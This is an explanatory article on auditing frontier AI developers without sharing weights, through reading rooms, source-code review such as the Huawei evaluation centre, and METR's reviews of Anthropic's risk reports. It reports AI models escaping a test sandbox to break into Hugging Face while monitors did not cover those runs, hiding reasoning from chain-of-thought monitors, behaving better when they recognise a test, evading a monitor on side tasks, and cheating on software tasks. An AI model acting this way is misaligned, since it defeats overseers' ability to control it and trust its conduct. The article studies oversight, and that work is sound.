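# Auditing AI Models Without Handing Over the Weights: Reading Rooms, APIs, On-Site Inspection, Enclaves and Cryptographic Proofs

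## What developers keep secret and what auditors ask to see

In an AI audit, an outsider checks a developer's models or the developer's claims about them. The auditor may be a non-profit evaluator, a commercial firm or a government body. Most of what it needs to see is on the developer's computers. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models often object that access would expose the model itself and the trade secrets behind it. Several arrangements are meant to address that objection: supervised reading rooms, remote testing through an interface that the developer controls, work on the developer's premises, protected hardware, and cryptographic proofs that reveal only the fact proved. Judging these arrangements requires knowing what the developer wants to keep secret and what the auditor wants to find out.

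### Weights and the other secrets

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without repeating the training, which is the expensive part.

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once others have copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains that after people download weights a developer has published, no rollback reaches every copy, and a later fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of published models, warns that users can also undo the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. The same problems arise when weights are stolen.

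In February 2023 Meta sent its language model LLaMA to outside researchers it had approved, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classes the case as accidental exposure and attributes it to human and technical errors together with weak protections. Developers fear a similar leak from auditors, but Meta had given the researchers copies of the model, and an audit can be done without giving auditors a copy.

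Weights get most of the attention, but developers keep other things secret too. One is the model's architecture, which includes how many layers of computation it has, how wide they are and how they connect. Another is the training methods, from the preparation of data to the many small tricks that make a training run succeed. Developers also keep their research plans secret, and a competitor could learn a good deal about those plans from compute figures, which record how much computing power a developer has and how it divides that power among projects. Customer data concerns other people, so developers are not free to waive its confidentiality even if they would like to be open.

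Leaked methods could save a competitor a great deal of computing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. If that rate still holds, a company whose methods are two years (three halvings) out of date needs about eight times the computing for the same result, and a leak could close that gap at once.

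Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few central, locked-down servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. The two kinds of secret overlap somewhat, since weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless treat them as separate problems, and allow that a company might sensibly protect its weights at the fourth of their five security levels and its methods only at the second.

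### Four worries in one objection

Companies in every industry show confidential material to outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions financial auditors, prospective buyers, product-testing laboratories and the security specialists firms hire to attack their systems. Secrecy alone therefore does not settle whether an auditor may see something. It matters what the developer thinks will go wrong, and the confidentiality objection combines at least four different concerns.

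The most dramatic risk is theft of the weights. An auditor who works remotely needs credentials, which an attacker can steal if the auditor's network is insecure. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that attackers could then steal weights, remove safety controls or plant hidden behaviour in a model. To guard against this, the developer can keep the weights on its own systems and have the auditor either use the model through a controlled interface (structured access) or work on the developer's machines at its premises. These measures don't prevent a competitor from querying a model on a huge scale and training an imitation on its answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this. But the allegation concerned an interface that OpenAI sells to customers, so a few auditors, whose queries the developer can log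 and limit, probably add little to the risk.

An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry what it learned at one to the next, even if it never copies a file. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) take this risk seriously in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Locked servers don't prevent such leaks, but it helps to have narrow permissions, a workplace away from unrelated projects, non-disclosure agreements, and a waiting period before the evaluator may join a rival. US law already imposes such a period on certain senior bank examiners, who are barred for one year from taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects be a smaller risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight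 to a competitor. That seems right for people who change jobs, but it is less reassuring when an auditor has three competing clients in the same year.

A third worry is what the auditor publishes. Someone who has fine-tuned a model and probed its safety filters knows which harmful things it can do and how to get past the filters, and the public shares the developer's interest in keeping those details private. The developer can be given a right to redact the report, or the auditor can write a full version for the board and perhaps a regulator and a shorter one for everybody else. A right to redact is easy to abuse, since an embarrassing finding and a dangerous one can appear in the same paragraph. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would therefore define the right narrowly, leave editorial control with the evaluator, and have the evaluator state whether the redacted material affects the conclusions.

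Legal exposure is the concern that technology can do least to reduce. An auditor's notes may become evidence in a lawsuit. For example, a federal court ordered the US bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's forensic report on a data breach at the bank. A contract can oblige the auditor to warn the developer of any such demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but it cannot erase the finding. Charnock, Williams and colleagues concede that developers will largely have to bear this risk, because an assessment that could never find anything improper would give no assurance. They also consider it unfair that, while audits are voluntary, a developer that lets auditors in takes on a risk that a developer that refuses them avoids. One remedy they list is an exit clause that lets the developer withdraw before publication. This seems to me no remedy for the public, because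 it would protect the developer exactly when the findings are worst.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Auditors and developers usually describe access by how far into the model it reaches.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. It might ask a model a hundred times, in different wordings, for help breaking into a computer network, and count the refusals.

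Grey-box access adds limited signals from inside the model, or permission to fine-tune it. One such signal is the set of probabilities a language model assigns to the candidates for each next word. If the model answers "no" to a question, these probabilities show whether "yes" was almost as likely or very unlikely, which the output alone does not reveal.

White-box access lets an auditor run any analysis on the model's internals. For example, the auditor could record the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing an input) and look for a pattern that appears only when the model is being tested. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights to do this. If the analysis runs on the developer's machines and only the results come out, the auditor has "de facto" white-box access.

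The boundaries between access levels are somewhat loose. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues list it under grey-box. Risk also doesn't rise neatly with the level of access. The probabilities in the grey-box example can help an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, and stolen credentials are a danger at every level. But deeper access lets auditors find weaknesses that questions and answers alone do not reveal.

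### From the model to its use inside the company

All three levels describe access to a model, and they suit questions about the model, such as whether it can find an unknown flaw in a web browser or explain how to make a nerve agent. Most outside evaluations of frontier models have addressed questions of this type, with the evaluator testing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) through a remote interface.

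Internal use is a developer's use of its own models in its research, development and operations, often before any public release. Even a full copy of the weights would not show an auditor what a model is doing inside the company or under what controls, because the weights hold no record of the jobs it ran, the passwords it had, or whether anyone read the logs. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole. Besides model internals, they want auditors to have access to training processes, the allocation of compute, governance records and interviews with staff.

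In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests of hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of this activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, so a check tied to public release would not have covered it.

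An auditor could examine much of the evidence on internal use, such as activity logs, permission settings and compute accounts, without access to the weights, which developers most fear losing. But these records also reveal know-how and plans, and may include customer data or proof that the developer broke a promise. A developer may therefore be just as unwilling to share the records even when the weights are perfectly protected.

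Seven questions cover what an overseer would want to know about internal use.

1. **Which models run internally?** The answer should include research models that the public will never see, intermediate checkpoints, and versions with reduced safeguards.

2. **How much compute do they use?** Developers differ in how thoroughly they track this, as the non-profit evaluator METR found when it compared several of them. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) could keep itself running, or run more copies of itself, on computing power that nobody has accounted for.

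3. **What work are they given?** Models inside these companies write code and run experiments. They also help to train, evaluate and monitor other models, where a fault in one can pass into the next.

4. **What permissions do they hold?** Some internal agents may be able to reach model weights, change the code behind live products or start training runs. An auditor would also ask which agents work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents do.

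5. **Does monitoring catch misbehaviour?** Charnock, Williams and colleagues break this down into whether monitors cover the activity, whether they flag harmful behaviour reliably, and whether someone reviews the flags in time. A good coverage figure can mislead. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, yet its monitors of model reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

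6. **How much do they speed up research?** Developers increasingly use models to automate parts of their own AI research. If the work goes much faster as a result, an audit goes out of date sooner, and an overseer has less time to react to what it finds. The share of code that models write does not answer the question, because faster coding need not mean equally faster research.

7. **Is the account complete?** An auditor may check every document it receives and still miss the one that matters. Gaps can be innocent: METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that some activity in the Hugging Face incident was missing from the investigators' data. They can also be deliberate. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out material deception by the company. They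 judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

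## Source-code review rooms: patent courts and the Huawei evaluation centre

American patent courts and the British government have both had to let outsiders examine software that its owner wanted to keep secret. Both used secure reading rooms, where outsiders read the code under supervision and left without a copy. The rooms protected the code fairly well, but the British reviewers could not be sure that the code they read was the code running on Huawei's equipment.

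### Reading a competitor's code in a patent case

A company that sues over a software patent usually has to show how the defendant's program works. The evidence is in the source code, the human-readable text from which engineers build the program, and the two companies are often competitors. The parties can base their confidentiality rules on a template, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, which has an optional section on source code.

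The other side's outside lawyers may see the code, but its in-house lawyers may not, even if they have clearance for other highly confidential papers. An outside expert must never have worked for either party or a competitor of either, and must not be expected to do so. The side that hires the expert first sends the code's owner a CV and a list of everyone who has paid the expert for work in the field over the past five years. The owner then has 14 days to object. If they cannot agree, a judge decides, and the owner must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for this expert to see the code.

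The code sits on a secured computer with no connection to the internet or to other machines, in a secured room that is normally at the office of the owner's lawyers. Reviewers can search the code but may not copy any of it onto a device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure nobody records or transmits anything. Reviewers can ask for paper copies of limited portions that they reasonably need for court papers, expert reports or testimony. They must lock these copies away, may not scan them, and must keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

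Companies have disputed the terms of source-code review in court. Apple once asked a court to presume that any request beyond 30 pages was excessive, and to cap printing at 250 pages or a tenth of the code, whichever was greater. The court rejected both numbers as arbitrary, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2014). In a 2013 case, which the firm summarises in *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, the judge let Apple ban mobile phones from the review room and make reviewers take their notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents* reports that court orders have generally become stricter, and that some allow only handwritten notes or put a proctor in the room.

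None of this stops a reviewer from remembering the code. An optional clause in the template therefore bars anyone who has seen the material from helping to draft or amend patent claims on the same subject until two years after the case ends. Without it, a reviewer could word a new claim to cover what the competitor's program already does. A similar clause could be useful for AI evaluators who have several developers as clients. A developer could bar them from work where its secrets would help a competitor, such as advising on training methods, but leave them free to audit other developers.

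Two features of the patent room would be harder to apply to AI audits. First, a judge oversees the process, and a party that marks material as secret without good reason risks sanctions, whereas a developer hosting a voluntary audit can refuse access. Second, reviewers may use what they learn only in the lawsuit, but an AI auditor who found something dangerous would need permission to tell others.

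### A centre that Huawei paid for and the government supervised

Huawei, a Chinese company, makes equipment for telephone and internet networks. As its sales to British operators grew, the UK government wanted to know whether the equipment was safe. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists examine the company's source code and equipment for weaknesses.

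Huawei employed these specialists and funded the centre. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, ran it. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) records that the committee objected to a "self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ employees to take over.

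In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, considered and rejected the idea of having someone other than Huawei employ the centre's staff. He conceded that the staff appeared to have a conflict of interest, but thought that employment by Huawei was the surest way to keep their full access to its code, products and engineers. Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for anyone outside the company. AI developers have confidentiality agreements with customers and suppliers too, so an outside auditor could face the same obstacle.

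The government strengthened supervision instead, with an Oversight Board in place from 2014. GCHQ supplied the board's chair and had the final say in any disagreement. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and officials and network operators filled most of the other seats. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior staff. All staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months. By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). They had just moved into a building that the government had approved as secure and Huawei had approved to hold all of its source code.

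Each year the government also paid for an audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. Ernst & Young checked matters such as budget, hiring and the choice of work, and found no major concerns. However, the HCSEC Oversight Board had agreed that the auditors would not judge the quality of the technical work or whether the whole arrangement was appropriate, so the audits left the committee's original objection largely unanswered.

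From 2012, the Huawei evaluation centre sent each finding simultaneously to the government's technical experts, the affected operators and Huawei, so the company could not withhold bad news. In rare cases of national significance, the experts could keep the details from Huawei while British operators protected their networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that this happened in 2019. In 2018, the centre's staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators.

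### Was it the code in the network?

Network equipment doesn't run source code. Build tools, including a program called a compiler, first turn the source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions. Huawei released the binary and an operator installed it. To know that they had read the right code, the reviewers needed to do the following:

1. Obtain all the source code for a product, along with the tools and settings that Huawei used to build it.
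2. Build the binary themselves on a clean machine.
3. Compare their binary with the one Huawei released. Harmless differences, such as a build date, don't matter.
4. Check that the released binary is the one running in the network.

The Board called a successful comparison "binary equivalence". It is evidence only that the code matches, and matching code can still be full of security holes.

Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only a subset of the source code to send to the centre in Banbury, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). Huawei agreed to deliver everything again, and all the new packages contained more code than the old ones.

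The second step was harder. Huawei's own engineers could not reliably build a product twice and get a consistent binary. They worked with the centre on four trial products, and by July 2018 they could build one of them consistently. The following March, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that no British operator had been able to install even that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked. The Board concluded that nobody could be confident that the code examined in Banbury was exactly the code used to build the binaries in British networks. The builds were inconsistent mostly because of untidy engineering. Build machines held leftovers from earlier jobs, some tools could produce different output from the same input, and components with apparently identical version numbers differed significantly.

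The Strategist's *Huawei*, an Australian commentary, probably goes too far in inferring that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant to the products in use. A flaw in one version of a program may well appear in a closely related version, and the Board credited the centre with making the defects in deployed equipment fairly well understood. A mismatch between the reviewed code and the deployed code does more to undermine a clean result, because finding no flaw in one is weak evidence about the other.

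In its reply, Huawei (2019) nevertheless presented the Board's report as confirmation that its equipment had no backdoors (secret ways in). The Board had reported that the government's experts did not believe the defects they had found came from Chinese state interference, which is a much weaker claim. The centre could hardly have supported the stronger one while the matching problem remained unsolved. GCHQ had also warned years earlier that, even with the right code, nobody can go through more than a million lines and be certain of having found everything.

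A year later the centre had matched eight product builds to their source code. But the HCSEC Oversight Board described this as a bespoke project, because Huawei's normal build process still did not routinely produce matching binaries, and the government's experts doubted that the improvement would last. The centre also had to examine five versions of a single 5G base station for four operators. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the Board noted further progress on matching but complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the government's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed.

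### What an AI auditor could read

An AI developer could use a room like this for anything its staff have written, including training code, the software that monitors internal agents, permission settings and policies, and documents like the confidential risk reports that METR has reviewed.

Monitoring code is a good candidate for source-code review. A reader can trace which agents' activity reaches the monitor, which jobs bypass it, what triggers a flag and who receives the flag. If OpenAI's code or settings recorded that its monitors skipped the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in, a careful reader could have found the gap beforehand.

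An auditor, by contrast, would learn almost nothing from reading the weights. None of the billions of numbers in the file corresponds on its own to a rule such as "refuse to help with weapons". The model's behaviour depends on how all these numbers act together on a particular input, so the auditor has to run the model and study its answers or its activations. The room then needs powerful computers and analysis software. Even for ordinary code, the Banbury analysts depended on tools that scanned whole products. An auditor at an offline computer would have to persuade the developer to install such tools.

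Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. The auditors would learn less of the sensitive material this way, but they would have to trust the summariser and whoever chose its input.

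Bank inspections and mergers offer two variations. European Central Bank inspectors work at the bank itself, in a lockable room, with read-only access to its systems. They therefore see the bank's working records, whereas the Banbury reviewers saw a package prepared for them. In a merger, competition law limits what two rivals may tell each other before the deal closes, so they can set up a "clean room" in which a small separate team studies sensitive data from both companies, such as prices, and passes on only agreed summaries. The team can read a great deal because the companies control what comes out. An AI developer could combine the two approaches by giving auditors read-only access to its live systems and checking only the notes and reports that leave the room.

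### Matching an AI system to what was inspected

For monitoring code, an auditor can follow much the same steps as the Banbury reviewers, and should also compare the settings, since one changed line can switch a monitor off for a whole group of agents. Weights need a different method. To rebuild them from the training code, somebody would have to pay for the training run again. Even then, small differences in how the chips order and round their calculations would usually produce slightly different numbers. So the auditor compares files:

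1. **Fingerprint the inspected model.** The auditor computes a short string from the weights file. If even one weight changes, the string changes.
2. **Fingerprint the model in use.** Somebody does the same for the weights on the servers that the company's staff and agents rely on. If the developer's own software reports the result, the auditor is taking the developer's word for it. The auditor could watch the check being made, or use protected hardware or a cryptographic proof that a given answer came from a given set of weights.
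3. **Compare what surrounds the weights.** The same model can behave quite differently with other standing instructions, tools or safety filters. An innocent mismatch is possible as well, because developers often run a compressed copy of a model, and its fingerprint will differ from the original's.
4. **Repeat after changes.** Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

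If every step succeeds, the auditor knows that the inspected model is in use, but the developer may still be running a second model that nobody has inspected.

A code room is better suited to the question about permissions than to the other six about internal use, because developers largely write permissions down in code and settings. It can answer about half of the question about monitoring. A reader can learn what the monitor is supposed to cover and where its flags go, but somebody has to test it to find out how often it misses misbehaviour. Deployment settings may show which models run internally, at least on the day of the visit. Code reveals little about how much computing the models use, what work they do or how far they speed up research. That evidence is in logs, accounts and staff experience. A developer could bring such records into the room, but the auditor would then have to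 ask who had selected them.

A room stocked by the developer cannot establish that the material in it is complete. The British experts found a partial remedy in June 2018, when the HCSEC Oversight Board met at Huawei's site in Shanghai. Huawei presented its intended process for managing software components, with some evidence that its engineers followed it. The experts then picked one widely used component, the encryption library OpenSSL, and had specific queries about it run on Huawei's live development database. The Board reported that Huawei was permitting an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some with known vulnerabilities. An AI auditor could do something similar by picking one internal agent and watching while the developer's staff look up everything that agent has permission to do.

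## Reading confidential risk reports: METR's reviews

The British reviewers read what Huawei's engineers had built. A developer can also let outsiders read a confidential document that explains why it believes its models are safe enough to use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls such a document a risk report. It publishes an edited version, and since 2025 it has shown the unedited text to the evaluator METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's evidence could help malicious actors and that some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive.

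A full review goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic gives a small team at METR the whole report and shows which passages it plans to cut. A non-disclosure agreement covers the material.
2. The team asks questions in a shared chat channel, in comments on the document or on calls.
3. METR sends Anthropic a draft review, and Anthropic may correct or strengthen its own report in response.
4. Anthropic checks the review for confidential material, which it may remove, and METR publishes.

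Nobody outside the company needs the weights for this kind of review. The reports deal largely with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and much of their argument is about the company's internal use of the model. Several of the dangers Anthropic considers could arise while a misaligned model is working for Anthropic. For example, the model could poison the training data of its successors or keep an unauthorised copy of itself running on the company's computers.

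### The pilot of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that the company's models of summer 2025, Claude Opus 4 and its update Opus 4.1, posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. The report defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nonpublic material its team saw. Besides the full report, Anthropic supplied a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, unedited samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a capability threshold. The public version left out details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR thought the cuts were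 reasonable. Only the cuts about differences between models affected its assessment. They included an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing) had gone into Opus 4. METR could not directly verify that estimate.

The team also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which makes the monitors less useful. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

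That correction was relevant to the main disagreement between Anthropic and METR. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly accepted this, but thought the model might do simpler misaligned reasoning, or recognize that it was being tested, without this ever appearing in the written text. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities.

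METR had hoped to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies but is very little support for a whole checklist.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covers the newer model Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluators read five passages missing from the public version of the risk report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. The passages had little influence on their conclusions, but the answers changed several of their criticisms, not always in Anthropic's favour.

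For example, Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than its predecessors at completing a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing when told to try. Anthropic privately added that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had given the unscanned tasks a basic check by hand, and further scans had produced reassuring results, so METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

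METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it had two major objections to Anthropic's argument. First, Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without examining in depth whether the model recognised them as tests and behaved better because of it. Second, the report contained little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. METR's own tests gave some reason for caution about the model's character, because Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks.

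Two of the recommendations concern internal use. METR urged Anthropic to extend monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. It also suggested a broad analysis of how the company uses AI systems internally and what opportunities for sabotage this gives those systems. An overseer would probably expect such an analysis at the start of a risk report.

In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a different part of Anthropic's case. If models could take over research, especially AI research, progress might become dangerously fast. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of this causing a catastrophe as very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. But Opus 4.6 already did so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that Anthropic could learn little from them about its limits,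 so it relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees.

The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR found several weaknesses:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people could have put the chance at 45% and still ticked the box that counted as a no.
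- The survey announced that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and a heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Either could nudge people towards a low answer.
- Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic went back to those five for clarification, but not to the people whose answers implied less risk.
- METR's earlier experiments on programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people judge AI's effect on their own work accurately.

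Even a perfect survey on this question would have missed part of the danger. METR pointed out that models could do all the engineering and run and analyse all the experiments while humans still chose the direction. Research might then speed up enormously without being fully automated.

The evaluators had the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and some results of Anthropic's internal checks for signs of faster research. They saw no reason to think that the conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, though they had only the company's summaries of them. They learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR had written in its March review that all five changed their answers, so reading the unredacted report had not been enough to catch the mistake, which came out in later correspondence.

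METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model was automating an important field of research. The March review had also drawn confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. Evaluators have no such record when a developer uses a model only internally or wants a verdict before release, so they would depend much more on the developer's report and whatever tests the developer permits.

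### October 2026: low risk, weak proof

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was much longer than the pilot. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says that the report is 186 pages long and that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic makes three arguments about misalignment, and if one fails, the others may still hold. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

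Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

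These judgements are compatible. A bank can be sure that a new clerk can't open the vault even if it doesn't know whether the clerk is honest. But confidence based on inability weakens as models improve. By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

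The material Anthropic withheld mattered more this time than in March. Examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. This is probably the best argument for letting an outsider read the full text. It also shows why it isn't enough for a developer to label a redaction as commercially sensitive or dangerous to publish, since an accurately labelled passage may still be the one that would change a reader's mind.

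The October reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. The earlier teams had also drawn on written answers and other internal files.

### Comparing several developers

A review of one company's document cannot show whether the company is better or worse than its competitors. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined several developers over the same period, February and March. On its website, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments.

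The Frontier Risk Report assesses companies over a period, whereas most risk assessments concern a single model at its public release. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a company a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk. It says that the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access made it possible to state the limits of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Periodic assessment is clearly better for covering internal use, because an assessment of everything in use between two dates can at least include research models that the company never releases.

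The comparison also showed that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their internal compute. If one company attributes its compute to particular agents and projects while another has only a rough total, an evaluator will get a much better answer from the first, even if both are equally willing to help. An overseer who wants comparable figures would therefore have to decide what developers must record before asking for the records.

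### What a reader cannot check

METR could judge Anthropic's redactions because it had the text before and after the cuts. It had no such check on facts that never entered the report. In March, METR noted that Anthropic had privately told it things that the report did not reflect, and that METR had not reviewed whether each omission was appropriate. There may be other facts that Anthropic did not mention even in private.

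The pilot's checklist was an attempt to deal with this. One item asked Anthropic to confirm that it had withheld nothing its researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous autonomous capabilities. METR also asked that employees be able to read their employer's answers. A developer that wanted to conceal something would then have to lie in writing, in front of staff who might know better. This deters deliberate concealment, but only if the knowledgeable employees are willing to speak up. It does not deter unintentional errors, such as Anthropic's first answer about training pressure, which was wrong without any sign of bad faith.

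Disclosed redactions and follow-up questions arguably narrow the gap a good deal. Readers of the pilot report can see where Anthropic made cuts, and have METR's word that the cuts affect nothing else. Questions exposed the mistaken checklist answer, the flawed experiment and the miscounted survey response, but in all three cases Anthropic volunteered or looked up the facts. A developer trying to game the process could answer narrowly and leave the evaluator with nothing to follow up. The reviews are therefore better evidence of how the format works with a cooperative developer than of how it would work with a hostile one.

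Anthropic also had the right to veto the reviews of March, May and October 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing in October and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. In March, METR reworded one minor point that would have revealed too much about training. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the March and May reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if either had not appeared, but they would not have known why. METR said in both reviews that it wanted to drop the general veto and keep only a check for confidential material.

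Another problem is that a developer can use the drafts to repair its argument before the public sees it. METR's list of issues with the pilot report shrank from 23 in an earlier version of the review to 12 in the published one, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. The repairs are welcome, but they hide how good the company's reasoning was before an outsider helped. In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews, one of the report as first received and one that accounts for revisions. METR (2026) recommends the first to readers.

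Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the reviewer more than to the format. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has twice said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which suggests that it isn't merely being polite. But in every review from the pilot to November 2026, it accepted the company's overall conclusion about risk. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator working under these terms concludes that the risk is high and Anthropic has to either stop using a valuable model or publicly reject the finding.

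Even a fully independent reader would lack a standard to apply, whereas a financial auditor can check a company's accounts against accounting rules. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. METR therefore has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough, and another competent reader could decide differently.

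A risk report can address nearly all seven questions about internal use, but mostly through the developer's own summary. The August report includes notes on how it covers unreleased models, and refers to one model only as "Model 2". The report on Opus 4.6 said the model was not expected to get more access than a single employee without further safeguards, which is much less detailed than a list of what each agent can access. A reader can learn how monitoring works and how much activity it covers, but must take the company's word for how much it catches. To test that, evaluators need to try to evade the monitors, as METR did at Anthropic in March 2026. For the speed of research, METR recommended tracking measures such as spending on research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms over time, which would be harder to influence than a survey.

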